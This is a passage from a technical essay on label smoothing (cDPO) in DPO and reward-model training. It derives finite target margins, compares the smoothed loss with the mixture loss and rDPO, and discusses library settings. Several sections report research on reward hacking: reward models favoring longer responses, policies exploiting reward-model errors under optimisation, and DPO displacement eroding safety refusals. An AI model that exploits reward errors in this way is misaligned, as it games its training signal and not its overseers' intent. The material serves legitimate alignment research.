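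The bandit example partly supports this objection. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao show that after one gradient step from equal scores, the gap between two arms is proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). Arm 1 has 461 net wins even if it loses to arm 3, which has 1. One step therefore ranks arm 1 first, though the gaps are still far from their true sizes. Their remedy, which gradually replaces the labels with the model's own predictions, is meant to keep this advantage during longer training.

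In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li assume early stopping and analyse training over a limited number of steps instead of at convergence. In their model, the correct answer to each prompt is one of two single tokens. The network represents each prompt as a vector of length 1, and these vectors cluster around two directions, one for each correct answer. They train only the last layer and flip each label independently with probability η.

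At the start, every margin is 0 and every pair has a gradient weight of 0.5. Early training therefore moves the last layer towards the difference between the average over prompts labeled with the first answer and the average over prompts labeled with the other. Flipping labels at rate η multiplies the size of this difference by 1 − 2η but, given enough data, barely changes its direction. A flip rate of 0.25 halves the difference and leaves the ranking of new pairs nearly unchanged.

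Im and Li prove that, with high probability, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

Here c is a constant, d is the number of features and γ measures how tightly the vectors cluster. The flip rate η must stay below 1/2 by a gap that shrinks roughly as √(log N / N), where N is the number of pairs. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²), so a flip rate of 0.4 requires at least 25 times as many pairs as clean labels do. At a flip rate of 1/2, the labels carry no information and the expected error is 50%.

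This answers only part of the objection. If the data are scarce or the two clusters overlap, flipped labels can make the ranking wrong even when training stops early. With plentiful, well-separated data, the theorem supports the objection, because many flipped labels do little harm early in training. The theorem also covers only the number of wrongly ranked pairs, so it doesn't show whether the margins of correctly ranked pairs are too wide.

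The formal version also has very restrictive conditions. If 2φ is the angle between the two mean directions and δ is a number that limits the training time, it requires

γ / (5(γ + 2)) − cos φ − 2√δ > 0

The first term is always below 0.2, so δ must be below 0.01. For DPO, this keeps every margin within about 0.01 of zero, where the loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.688, so the proof covers only the very start of training. Since cos φ must also be below 0.2, the mean directions must be at least 157° apart. The condition tan φ ≤ √(log N) then requires more than e^24 pairs, or about 26 billion, which is far more than a practical dataset would contain.

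In experiments closer to practice, Im and Li trained all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on datasets that test for particular attitudes, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. With DPO and two other losses, accuracy held up to higher flip rates on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the model's internal representations of the two classes were far apart, than on "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer together. Stopping after two epochs therefore didn't make the flips harmless. But the responses were only a few tokens long, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to ordinary dialogue.

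Overoptimisation can begin within the first epoch. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. With a weak KL penalty, GPT-4's comparisons showed that the summaries were best after about 25% of the data and then got worse. Repeated training on the same label can't be the cause, because each pair had contributed at most one update by then. More likely, the updates added up through features that many pairs share, such as length. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found that larger gaps between the likelihoods of better and worse responses don't necessarily improve a model and may harm it. Neither result separates the effect of wrong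 labels from other causes of overoptimisation.

Early stopping is a serious alternative to changing the loss. Wu and colleagues show that it acts much like a penalty on the size of the weights. But the stopping time in their proof depends on the true weights, which a developer doesn't know, so the developer has to choose it with a validation set. The labels in that set are noisy too, and the point of lowest validation loss may not be the point of highest accuracy. The same stopping time also applies to the whole dataset. In the bandit example, stopping early limits the effect of a lucky win by arm 3, but stopping early would limit arm 3 in the same way if it really were the best option.

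## The smoothed loss and its finite target margin

Early stopping ends training for every pair at once. Label smoothing instead gives each pair a margin at which its own loss is lowest, and past that margin the pair no longer pushes its two scores apart. The change to the formula is small. The plain loss sets the cross-entropy target to 1. Label smoothing sets it to 1 − ε, where the smoothing value ε lies between 0 and 0.5, and gives the remaining ε to the rejected response:

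smoothed loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(Δ) − ε · log σ(−Δ)

The left term is the plain loss for the label the annotator recorded, weighted by 1 − ε, and the right term is the plain loss for the opposite label, weighted by ε. If ε is 0.1, training treats the single click on the Rayleigh answer as a 90% preference for it. An ε of 0 gives the plain loss, and an ε of 0.5 gives the target that Christiano and colleagues used for clips a person judged equally good.

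### The plain loss plus a charge on the margin

The two logarithms differ only by the margin. Multiplying the top and bottom of σ(−Δ) by e^(−Δ) gives

σ(−Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^Δ) = e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = e^(−Δ) · σ(Δ)

so log σ(−Δ) = log σ(Δ) − Δ. Substituting this into the smoothed loss gives

−(1 − ε) · log σ(Δ) − ε · [log σ(Δ) − Δ] = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ

The smoothed loss is therefore the plain loss plus ε times the margin, which is why the best margin is finite. At a margin of 4, the plain loss is 0.018, so widening the margin further can reduce it by at most 0.018 in total. With ε at 0.1, the added term grows by 0.1 for each extra point of margin.

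When the margin is negative, the added term, ε times the margin, lowers the loss. In the misclick example, where the margin is −4 and ε is 0.1, the loss falls from 4.018 to 3.618. It is still large because the smoothed loss grows by almost 1 − ε for each point that a very negative margin falls. The smoothed loss also grows by almost ε for each point that a very large margin rises. With ε at 0.1, it therefore grows about nine times as fast when the model strongly disagrees with the label as when it agrees excessively.

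### Where the loss is lowest

The slope of the plain loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)), and the charge adds ε to it. Reversing the sign gives the gradient weight of the smoothed loss:

weight = 1 − ε − σ(Δ)

Chowdhury and colleagues write the same weight as (1 − ε) · σ(−Δ) − ε · σ(Δ). The first term is the upward push from the recorded label, and the second subtracts the downward push from the opposite label. The two expressions for the weight are equal because σ(−Δ) = 1 − σ(Δ).

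Smoothing thus subtracts ε from the plain weight at every margin. The plain weight lies between 0 and 1 and never reaches 0, but the smoothed weight lies between −ε and 1 − ε and crosses zero once, where σ(Δ) = 1 − ε. At that point the odds of the chosen response are (1 − ε)/ε, and the margin is the logarithm of the odds, so the target margin is

Δ* = log((1 − ε) / ε)

The table gives it for six smoothing values, along with the loss at the target and the curvature there.

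| Smoothing value ε | Target margin | Loss at the target | Curvature at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 0.056 | 0.0099 |
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 0.199 | 0.0475 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.500 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.24 |

The target margin changes fastest when ε is small. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the target by 1.65, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers it by only 0.44. Even an ε of 0.001 gives a finite target of 6.91.

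The formula has the same form as the one for split votes, log(k / (n − k)). One label with ε at 0.1 has the same best margin as ten unsmoothed labels of which nine favor the Rayleigh answer. But the comparison breaks down when a pair really does have several labels. If ten annotators all pick the Rayleigh answer and training smooths each label with ε at 0.1, the best margin is still 2.20, because averaging ten identical targets gives the same target. Votes that are already split also end up with a smaller margin. If a share q of the annotators picks the Rayleigh answer, the average target is

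q · (1 − ε) + (1 − q) · ε

With three votes out of four and ε at 0.1, the smoothed target probability is 0.7 instead of 0.75, and the best margin falls from 1.10 to 0.85. Smoothing is therefore better suited to datasets with one label per pair. When a pair has many labels, their proportions already give a finite target margin unless the annotators are unanimous.

### One pair at four margins

Suppose that the sky pair starts with equal scores and that ε is 0.1.

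| Margin Δ | Plain weight | Smoothed weight | Plain loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.169 | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.018 | 0.418 |

At a margin of 0, the term that smoothing adds is zero, so the two losses are equal, and the smoothed weight is 80% of the plain one. If every pair starts at a margin of 0, as in DPO, the first step of gradient descent has the same direction under both losses but is 20% shorter under the smoothed loss. A higher learning rate would cancel this difference. As the margin grows, the ratio of the smoothed weight to the plain one falls, reaching 63% at a margin of 1 and zero at 2.20.

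At a margin of 4, the smoothed weight is −0.082, so the next step reduces the margin. The smoothed loss there is 0.418, about the same as at a margin of 1.

A margin that starts at 0 and moves freely in small steps approaches 2.20 from below, slowing as it gets closer, so it never reaches 4. A margin can still overshoot its target if the steps are too large, if updates for similar pairs also raise it, or if an earlier stage of training used the plain loss. In the continuous approximation from the previous section, the smoothed loss lowers a margin of 4 to 2.5 in about 28 units of time, while the plain loss would raise it to 4.4. Margins below the target rise more slowly under the smoothed loss, taking about 20 units to go from 0 to 2 instead of 8.4.

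### The floor of the loss and the curvature around it

At the target margin, σ(Δ*) is 1 − ε and σ(−Δ*) is ε. Putting these into the smoothed loss gives its lowest possible value:

H(ε) = −(1 − ε) · log(1 − ε) − ε · log ε

This is the binary entropy of ε, which measures the uncertainty in a yes-or-no event with probability ε. For ε = 0.1 it is 0.325, so a reward model that matches every smoothed target still has that average training loss, whereas the plain loss can approach zero. Developers therefore can't directly compare logged losses from training runs with different values of ε. They can subtract H(ε) from each loss, which leaves the KL divergence between the smoothed target and the prediction, or use a metric that doesn't depend on ε, such as accuracy on held-out pairs.

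The second derivative of the smoothed loss with respect to the margin Δ is σ(Δ) · (1 − σ(Δ)). The smoothing term εΔ is linear, so it contributes nothing. At the target margin, the second derivative equals ε(1 − ε), which is 0.09 for ε = 0.1. It is positive everywhere, so the target is the only minimum.

The curvature also determines how strongly the loss pulls a margin toward its target. Close to the target, the weight is roughly the curvature times the remaining distance, so the distance shrinks exponentially. It halves about every 7.7 units of time with ε at 0.1, but only every 70 units with ε at 0.01, because the curvature is about a ninth as large. In a short training run, such a small ε may make little practical difference, since most pairs will never get near the target margin of 4.60.

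The loss is also asymmetric around its minimum. With ε at 0.1, a margin one point below the target raises the loss by 0.059, while a margin one point above it raises the loss by 0.035.

### Finite weights on separable data

When only the final layer of a reward model is trainable, no finite weights minimise the plain loss on separable data. With smoothing, the loss of any pair grows without limit as its margin tends to infinity in either direction, so scaling up the weights eventually raises the total loss, and some finite set of weights minimises it.

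When the final layer has enough independent features to fit any set of margins, as in the earlier example of 4,096 features and 4,096 randomly labeled pairs, the solution gives every pair a margin of exactly 2.20. The weights can be found by solving a system of linear equations, so training becomes a regression with the same target for every pair. The reward model still ranks every pair as its label does, including the mislabeled ones, but the gaps between its scores are finite.

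### The target in DPO

In DPO the margin is βD, where D is the log-ratio log[π / π_ref] of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The smoothed loss puts the target for βD at log((1 − ε)/ε), so the target for D itself is

D* = log((1 − ε) / ε) / β

With ε and β both at 0.1, D* is about 22 nats (units of natural logarithm). In the earlier DPO example with a margin of 1, D was 10, a little less than half of this target.

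At the 22-nat target, the odds of the Rayleigh answer over the vague one are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, times what they were under the reference model. The change per token is much smaller. If both answers are 100 tokens long, the model can reach the target by raising the log-probability of each token in the chosen answer by 0.11 and lowering that of each token in the rejected answer by 0.11. This makes each token in the chosen answer about 12% more likely.

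The target for D depends on both β and ε. With ε fixed at 0.1, the target is 22 nats at β = 0.1, 4.4 nats at β = 0.5, and 44 nats at β = 0.05. Keeping it at 22 nats with β = 0.05 would require raising ε to 0.25. Two DPO runs with the same smoothing value can therefore push toward very different policies.

Chowdhury and colleagues also write out how the weight enters the DPO gradient. One step of gradient descent moves the policy's parameters in the direction

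β · (1 − ε − σ(Δ)) · [∇ log π(y_c | x) − ∇ log π(y_r | x)]

where ∇ log π is the direction that raises a response's log-probability fastest. Below the target, the step favors the chosen response over the rejected one. Above it, the sign changes and the step favors the rejected response, even if the label is right. The pull in either direction is weak near the target. A pair at 17 nats instead of 22 has a loss only 0.013 above the minimum.

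### From image classification to cDPO

Szegedy and colleagues at Google introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) for an image classifier with 1,000 categories. When the correct category has a target probability of 1, the loss keeps falling as its score rises further above the others, which they thought could cause overfitting. They took 0.1 of the probability away from the correct category and spread it evenly over all 1,000, so the correct category's target became 0.9001 and every other category's became 0.0001.

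The ε used in image classification means something slightly different from the smoothing value in preference training, because it is spread evenly over all categories, including the correct one. With only two categories, an ε of 0.1 gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05. This is equivalent to a smoothing value of 0.05 and raises the target margin from 2.20 to 2.94. PyTorch's general cross-entropy function follows the older image-classification convention, so developers who train a reward model as a two-class classifier can end up with half the smoothing they intended.

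Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, applied label smoothing to preference pairs in a 2023 note. Chowdhury and colleagues credit him with the name conservative DPO (cDPO) for DPO with the smoothed loss, which they derive from uniform flipping. If labels flip with probability ε, the model's probability for the recorded label is (1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ), much as in the 10% error assumption of Christiano and colleagues. The loss under this assumption is the negative logarithm of that weighted average. The smoothed loss takes the negative logarithms of σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) first and then averages them with the same weights, which makes it an upper bound on the loss under the flip assumption. The two losses are equal only at a margin of 0.

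The same loss can also train a separate reward model. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues, who looked for wrong labels in Anthropic's data, trained their reward model with it. *C2-DPO* (2025) lists cDPO among the successors of DPO, alongside IPO, which uses a squared error to reach a finite target.

### In code

With the PyTorch library, the smoothed loss takes two lines. Here `pi_c` and `pi_r` are the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, and `ref_c` and `ref_r` are the reference model's:

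```python
margin = beta * ((pi_c - ref_c) - (pi_r - ref_r))
loss = -(1 - eps) * F.logsigmoid(margin) - eps * F.logsigmoid(-margin)
```

For a reward model, the margin is the difference between the two scores. The second line can also be written with a linear penalty, as `F.softplus(-margin) + eps * margin`, since softplus(−Δ) is log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo* contains the two-term version of the loss. Torchtune is a library for fine-tuning language models, and its DPO loss has defaults of 0 for `label_smoothing` and 0.1 for β. The loss code doesn't check that `label_smoothing` is below 0.5. A developer who enters 0.9, mistaking the setting for the chosen response's target probability, gets a target margin of −2.20 and trains the model to prefer the rejected responses.

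EasyDeL, another training library, also sets `label_smoothing` to 0 by default and describes the parameter as a guard against overconfidence. ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.policy_loss_fn.dpo_loss module* documents the same default for the DPO loss in Trinity-RFT. Anyone who runs DPO with these libraries' default settings is therefore using the plain loss.

TRL is Hugging Face's library for training language models on preferences and rewards. According to version 0.9.4 of its *DPO Trainer* documentation, setting `label_smoothing` between 0 and 0.5 turns on cDPO. The same setting supplies the flip probability for the loss type `"robust"`, which is the rDPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. In the current edition of *DPO Trainer*, the setting still defaults to 0, but its description covers only the robust loss and another loss called EXO, and no longer mentions cDPO. A developer who wants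 the smoothed loss should check the code of the installed version before relying on this setting.

The same number has a very different effect under the robust loss. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the formula, which subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε) · loss(Δ) − ε · loss(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here loss(Δ) is the plain loss. Since loss(−Δ) = loss(Δ) + Δ, this simplifies to the plain loss minus εΔ/(1 − 2ε). The added term now lowers the loss as the margin grows instead of raising it, so there is no finite target. At ε = 0.1, which Hugging Face recommends for reproducing the rDPO paper, the term lowers the loss by 0.125 per point of margin. For EXO, ε must be greater than 0 because the formula takes its logarithm, and Hugging Face recommends 0.001.

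The plain, smoothed and robust losses all start at 0.693, so the first logged loss of a DPO run doesn't show which one is active. Calling the loss function directly with log-probabilities that give a margin of 4 distinguishes them. With ε at 0.1, the plain loss is 0.018, the smoothed loss is 0.418 and the robust loss is −0.482.

TRL's configuration also inherits a setting called `label_smoothing_factor` from Hugging Face's general-purpose trainer. That setting smooths the targets for next-token prediction, not the preference labels.

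Developers can also bypass the built-in settings. Hugging Face's *Training customization* shows how to replace the DPO loss by writing a subclass of the trainer and overriding its `compute_loss` method. The example there computes the log-ratio difference as `delta` and returns a different loss, the hinge loss. To get the smoothed loss instead, one changes only the return line, where `eps` is the smoothing value:

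```python
return (F.softplus(-self.beta * delta) + eps * self.beta * delta).mean()
```

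## What the finite target limits and what it leaves free

A pair at its target margin has a gradient weight of zero, so smoothed training would stop by itself if every pair reached its target. This may not happen, because the pairs share the network's parameters. An update for one pair also moves the margins of others, and the pairs' targets can conflict.

### A finite optimum is not a stopping rule

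Suppose a dataset contains four pairs so similar that the network gives them all the same margin, and one of the four has the wrong label. With ε at 0.1, the best shared margin is 0.85, as it was for three votes out of four. At that margin, each correct label pushes the margin up with a weight of 0.2, and the wrong label pushes it down with a weight of 0.6. These pushes cancel over the four pairs, but training uses small random batches. A batch that contains only the mislabeled pair lowers the margin, and later batches raise it again. The margin keeps moving around 0.85 until training ends or the developer reduces the learning rate to zero.

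A large network can also resolve the conflict by memorising the wrong label. If it finds an incidental detail that sets the mislabeled pair apart, such as a typo in the prompt, it can give all four pairs a margin of 2.20 in the direction of their own labels, which lowers the average smoothed loss from 0.611 to 0.325. Under the plain loss, memorising the same pair lowers the average from 0.562 towards zero, so smoothing roughly halves the gain from memorising here. Once the network has memorised the label, it gives the worse response a 90% chance of being preferred, and the pair's gradient weight is zero.

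Smoothing also barely slows memorising at the start. In the misclick example, with a margin of −4, the weight of the wrong label falls only from 0.982 to 0.882.

A developer therefore still needs a validation set or a fixed number of epochs to decide when to stop training. Smoothing reduces the damage that stopping late does to the scale of the scores, but it doesn't correct the ranking of mislabeled pairs that the network has memorised.

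### Scores on responses outside the dataset

The smoothed loss depends only on the margins of pairs in the dataset, so it sets no limit on the scores of other responses. Suppose chosen responses are typically 100 tokens longer than rejected ones, and a reward model reaches the target margin of 2.20 on these pairs by scoring length alone. If the score keeps rising at the same rate, a response 1,000 tokens longer than another scores 22 points higher.

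Reward models do learn to favor longer responses. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model on pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. With the plain loss, the correlation between length and score was 0.49. Smoothing doesn't remove the cause, because if the labels favor length, scoring longer responses higher also lowers the smoothed loss, at least until the margins reach their target.

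A policy is likely to find these responses because training optimizes it for high scores. How far this optimization can go before it stops helping depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured this in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to represent the true preferences. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the large one, then applied best-of-n selection to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each small model, they recorded the highest true reward reached at any n.

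This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when the labels were drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The plain loss already assumes this kind of noise, so the result may not carry over to misclicks or careless reading.

Aouad and colleagues trained with the plain loss and did not test smoothing. But they also prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward, and it holds however the reward model is trained:

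gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here s is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Smoothing may bring a reward model closer to this limit but can't raise the limit. If p is 1 and K is large, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%. Beyond a divergence of about log(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further from the reference model doesn't raise the limit, and it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors. The proof idealises the rewards as independent and normally distributed. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the true rewards were somewhat skewed.

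Smoothing could still make the scores of unfamiliar responses more accurate by changing which features the network learns. Duan and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. They trained two small models with and without smoothing, on 40,000 and 400,000 pairs, with clean labels and with 25% label noise. On RewardBench, a benchmark outside the training distribution, smoothing changed the average accuracy by between −3.4 and +7.2 points and raised it in six of the eight cases. But accuracy only measures how often the better of two given responses scores higher, so these results are little evidence of how smoothing affects the scores of the unusual responses that a policy finds when it searches for the highest score.

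### In DPO, both probabilities can fall

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its margin can grow while both responses become less likely. Smoothing doesn't prevent this, because it sets a target only for the difference between the two log-ratios. With ε and β both at 0.1, training can reach the 22-nat target by raising the log-probability of the Rayleigh answer by 11 nats and lowering that of the vague answer by 11. It can also reach the target by lowering the Rayleigh answer's log-probability by 10 and the vague answer's by 32. The loss is 0.325 in both cases, but in the second case the Rayleigh answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely.

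*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses the plain loss when each response appears in one pair and has its own parameter. The loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of all rejected responses go to zero and those of the chosen responses stay above zero. A policy can meet this condition while giving the chosen responses almost no probability and putting nearly all of it on responses that never appeared in the dataset. A finite target removes the need to push the rejected response's probability to zero, but it doesn't determine where the remaining probability should go.

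They also worked through a simple language model that ignores word order. Training it on one pair shifts probability from the chosen response towards a string that just repeats the word that the chosen response contains most often relative to the rejected one. If that word in the sky pair is "wavelengths", the favored string is "wavelengths wavelengths wavelengths" and so on.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses. In their smallest experiments, they trained a model on one prompt, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected response. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to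 "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.

In their analysis of a single pair of one-word responses, the chosen response's log-probability changes at a rate equal to the slope of the loss multiplied by a term that depends only on the network's internal representations. Below the target margin, smoothing makes the slope smaller but can't change its sign, so a probability that falls without smoothing would still fall, but more slowly.

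With only one pair, the gradient of any loss that depends on the margin points along the gradient of the margin. In the continuous approximation, plain and smoothed training therefore take the network through the same sequence of states at different speeds, and smoothed training stops at the target. At any margin, the chosen response has the same probability under both losses. Smoothing prevents only the displacement beyond the target. It may not prevent much, since a fall in the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 is only 4.4 nats, a fifth of the 22-nat target. With many pairs the two paths can differ, but Razin and colleagues report similar displacement with IPO, which also has a finite target.

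Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal and often lowered the other's too. Picking the chosen refusal at random instead of with a reward model gave similar results.

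These pairs are near-ties, where the label carries little information about safety. Smoothing with a single ε would still give each of them the full 22-nat target. Keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses had the least similar internal representations prevented the drop. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response prevented it too, but raised refusal rates less. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also names the similarity of the two responses as an important cause of displacement.

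### Smaller differences strengthen the KL penalty

With a separate reward model, smoothing also affects the policy through the size of the scores. The best policy is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), where β is the KL coefficient. Its odds for two responses to the same prompt are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between the two scores.

Suppose the reference model finds the two sky answers equally likely and β is 1. If a reward model trained with the plain loss has reached a margin of 4, the policy's odds for the Rayleigh answer are 55 to 1. With a smoothed reward model at its target margin of 2.20, they are 9 to 1. If these are the only possible responses, smoothing reduces the policy's KL divergence from the reference model from 0.60 to 0.37 nats with β unchanged.

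Because only the ratio r/β matters, multiplying every score difference by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. In the example, c is 0.55, so the smoothed reward model with β at 1 acts like the plain one with β at 1.82. Lowering β to 0.55 for the smoothed model would restore the odds of 55 to 1. Comparing the two reward models at the same β therefore changes the effective strength of the KL penalty as well as the loss. If the smoothed model leads to less overoptimisation, the developer might have got the same result by raising β with the plain one. The comparison would be fairer if the developer tuned β separately for each reward model, rescaled the scores to the same variance, or compared policies at the same KL divergence.

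In practice, smoothing doesn't shrink all differences equally. Suppose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model without further errors and each pair has unlimited labels. The best smoothed margin for a pair then depends on its true margin, as here for ε = 0.1:

| True margin | Best smoothed margin | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 71% |
| 4 | 2.05 | 51% |
| 8 | 2.19 | 27% |

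Small differences survive mostly intact and large ones are squeezed together just below 2.20. No single change of β can reverse this.

Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking of the scores, so smoothing has no effect on it unless the ranking changes. The conventional measure of its optimisation pressure, which Aouad and colleagues use, is log n − (n − 1)/n. This depends only on n and is about 8 nats at n = 8,192. A developer who uses best-of-n therefore gets no protection from smaller margins and benefits from smoothing only if it improves the ranking.

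Smoothing can also make the ranking worse. Suppose response A is truly 8 points better than C, B is 3 points better than D, and D is 3 points better than C. B is then 6 points better than C, and A is the best of the four. If the dataset compares only A with C, B with D, and D with C, smoothing with ε at 0.1 puts A 2.19 points above C. It puts B 1.83 points above D and D 1.83 points above C, so B ends up 3.67 points above C and ranks first. With unlimited labels, the plain loss would recover the true scores. Such chains are rare in datasets where each response appears once, but similar errors can happen when responses share features.

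### One target for a refusal and a near-tie

The squeezing is most severe when each pair has one label and the network can fit every label separately, because every pair then ends at the same margin. In Anthropic's data, Wang and colleagues found a mean margin of 9.16 for a pair with a refusal to give out a singer's home address and 0.0027 for a near-tie about a running routine. With ε at 0.1, the smoothed loss erases this difference by pulling the first margin down to 2.20 with a weight of −0.1 and pushing the second up to 2.20 with a weight of 0.4.

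If the reference model assigns equal probability to both responses to the address request and β is 1, a margin of 9.16 makes the odds about 9,500 to 1 in favor of the refusal. A margin of 2.20 makes them 9 to 1, so the policy would supply the address one time in ten. Lowering β to 0.24 brings the odds back to about 9,500 to 1, but β has the same effect on pairs with the same margin, so one of the two nearly identical questions about running also gets those odds over the other.

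The plain loss doesn't capture the strength of a preference either, since its target margin is infinite for both pairs. Under either loss, margins reflect differences in strength only while the network has not fitted each label separately. Annotators will disagree about many pairs like the running question and agree about most requests for home addresses, so a network that learns what such pairs have in common will give the home-address pairs larger margins. Smoothing then keeps the order of the margins and compresses the largest ones, as in the table above. Pair-specific targets are another remedy if the developer can measure how clear each preference is.

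With a fixed target, a new comparison can also shrink a score gap that it should confirm. Fisch and colleagues point out that this can happen under IPO when a third comparison agrees with two earlier ones. The same happens with smoothing. If A beat B and B beat C, with ε at 0.1, the best scores put A 4.39 points above C, which is two steps of 2.20. If the dataset then adds a comparison in which A beat C directly, that pair has its own target of 2.20, and the best gap between A and C falls to 3.27, even though the new label should have increased confidence that A is better.

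### What smoothing erases in image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had already shown that smoothing can erase useful information. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) studied distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". A teacher trained without smoothing may give a picture of a toy poodle a small probability of being a miniature poodle and a much smaller one of being a fish. The student learns from these probabilities which classes resemble each other. Smoothing assigns the same target to every wrong class, so it pushes the teacher towards giving them all equal probabilities. The paper found that smoothing often made teachers more accurate but their students worse.

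With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so smoothing has no similarities among wrong classes to erase. The margin can still differ from one example to another, and one of their experiments measured something close to this. They took 600 training images from two classes and estimated how much information the difference between the two classes' scores gave about which image the network had seen. Late in training with smoothing, the estimate fell to slightly above log 2, or one bit. One bit is just enough to identify the image's class, so the score difference carried almost no information about how typical or ambiguous the image was.

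In a reward model, the information lost would be the difference between the home address and the running routine. A policy trained against the reward model is in a similar position to the student, because it learns from the size of the score differences as well as their direction. But image classifiers typically train for many epochs and reward models often for only one or two, so a reward model may stop training well before its margins become uniform. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" also apply only within a comparison, so the same response could be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. A reward model scores each response separately, which makes it harder for all chosen responses to collapse into one group, as images of one class can.

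## Smoothing compared with correcting for flipped labels

Label smoothing needs no assumption about how labels go wrong. A developer who assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped, and who knows the flip rate η, can correct for the errors directly in two ways. We can compare both corrections with smoothing by setting ε = η in all three losses.

One correction, the mixture loss, puts the noise into the prediction by averaging the probabilities of the recorded label and its opposite before taking the logarithm:

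mixture loss = −log[(1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ)]

The other is the rDPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which subtracts a multiple of the margin from the plain loss where smoothing adds one:

rDPO loss = −log σ(Δ) − εΔ / (1 − 2ε)

In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) noticed the same opposition in image classification, where the mixture loss is called forward correction and the loss behind rDPO is called backward correction.

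### A random answer one time in ten

The 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed makes theirs a mixture loss. The predicted probability of the recorded choice is

0.9 · σ(Δ) + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.95 · σ(Δ) + 0.05 · σ(−Δ)

The paper thus assumes a flip rate of 5%. It makes this assumption instead of "applying a softmax directly", so the assumption changes the prediction and leaves the labels as the person gave them.

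Implementing the mixture as a soft label of 0.95 would instead give the smoothed loss with ε = 0.05, which handles labeling mistakes very differently. For a misclick at a margin of −4, the gradient weight is 0.932 with the soft label and 0.240 with the mixture.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested a version of the method on simulated robots in *B-Pref*. One of their simulated annotators reversed 10% of its labels. The reward loss they give is ordinary cross-entropy with no allowance for errors, and they chose not to assume that the learner knows what kind of mistakes the annotator makes. Both algorithms they tested often did poorly with this annotator, though they learned fairly efficiently from correct labels.

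### Reactions to a label the model rejects

The table gives the gradient weight and the loss for a single pair with ε at 0.1.

| Loss | Weight at −4 | Weight at 0 | Weight at 4 | Loss at −4 | Loss at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.018 |
| Smoothed | 0.882 | 0.4 | −0.082 | 3.618 | 0.418 |
| Mixture | 0.124 | 0.4 | 0.016 | 2.168 | 0.121 |
| rDPO | 1.107 | 0.625 | 0.143 | 4.518 | −0.482 |

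At a margin of −4, the model strongly disagrees with the label, and only the mixture loss takes this as evidence that the label is wrong. Its gradient weight works out to q − σ(Δ), where q is the probability that the label is unflipped, given the current scores:

q = (1 − ε) · σ(Δ) / [(1 − ε) · σ(Δ) + ε · σ(−Δ)]

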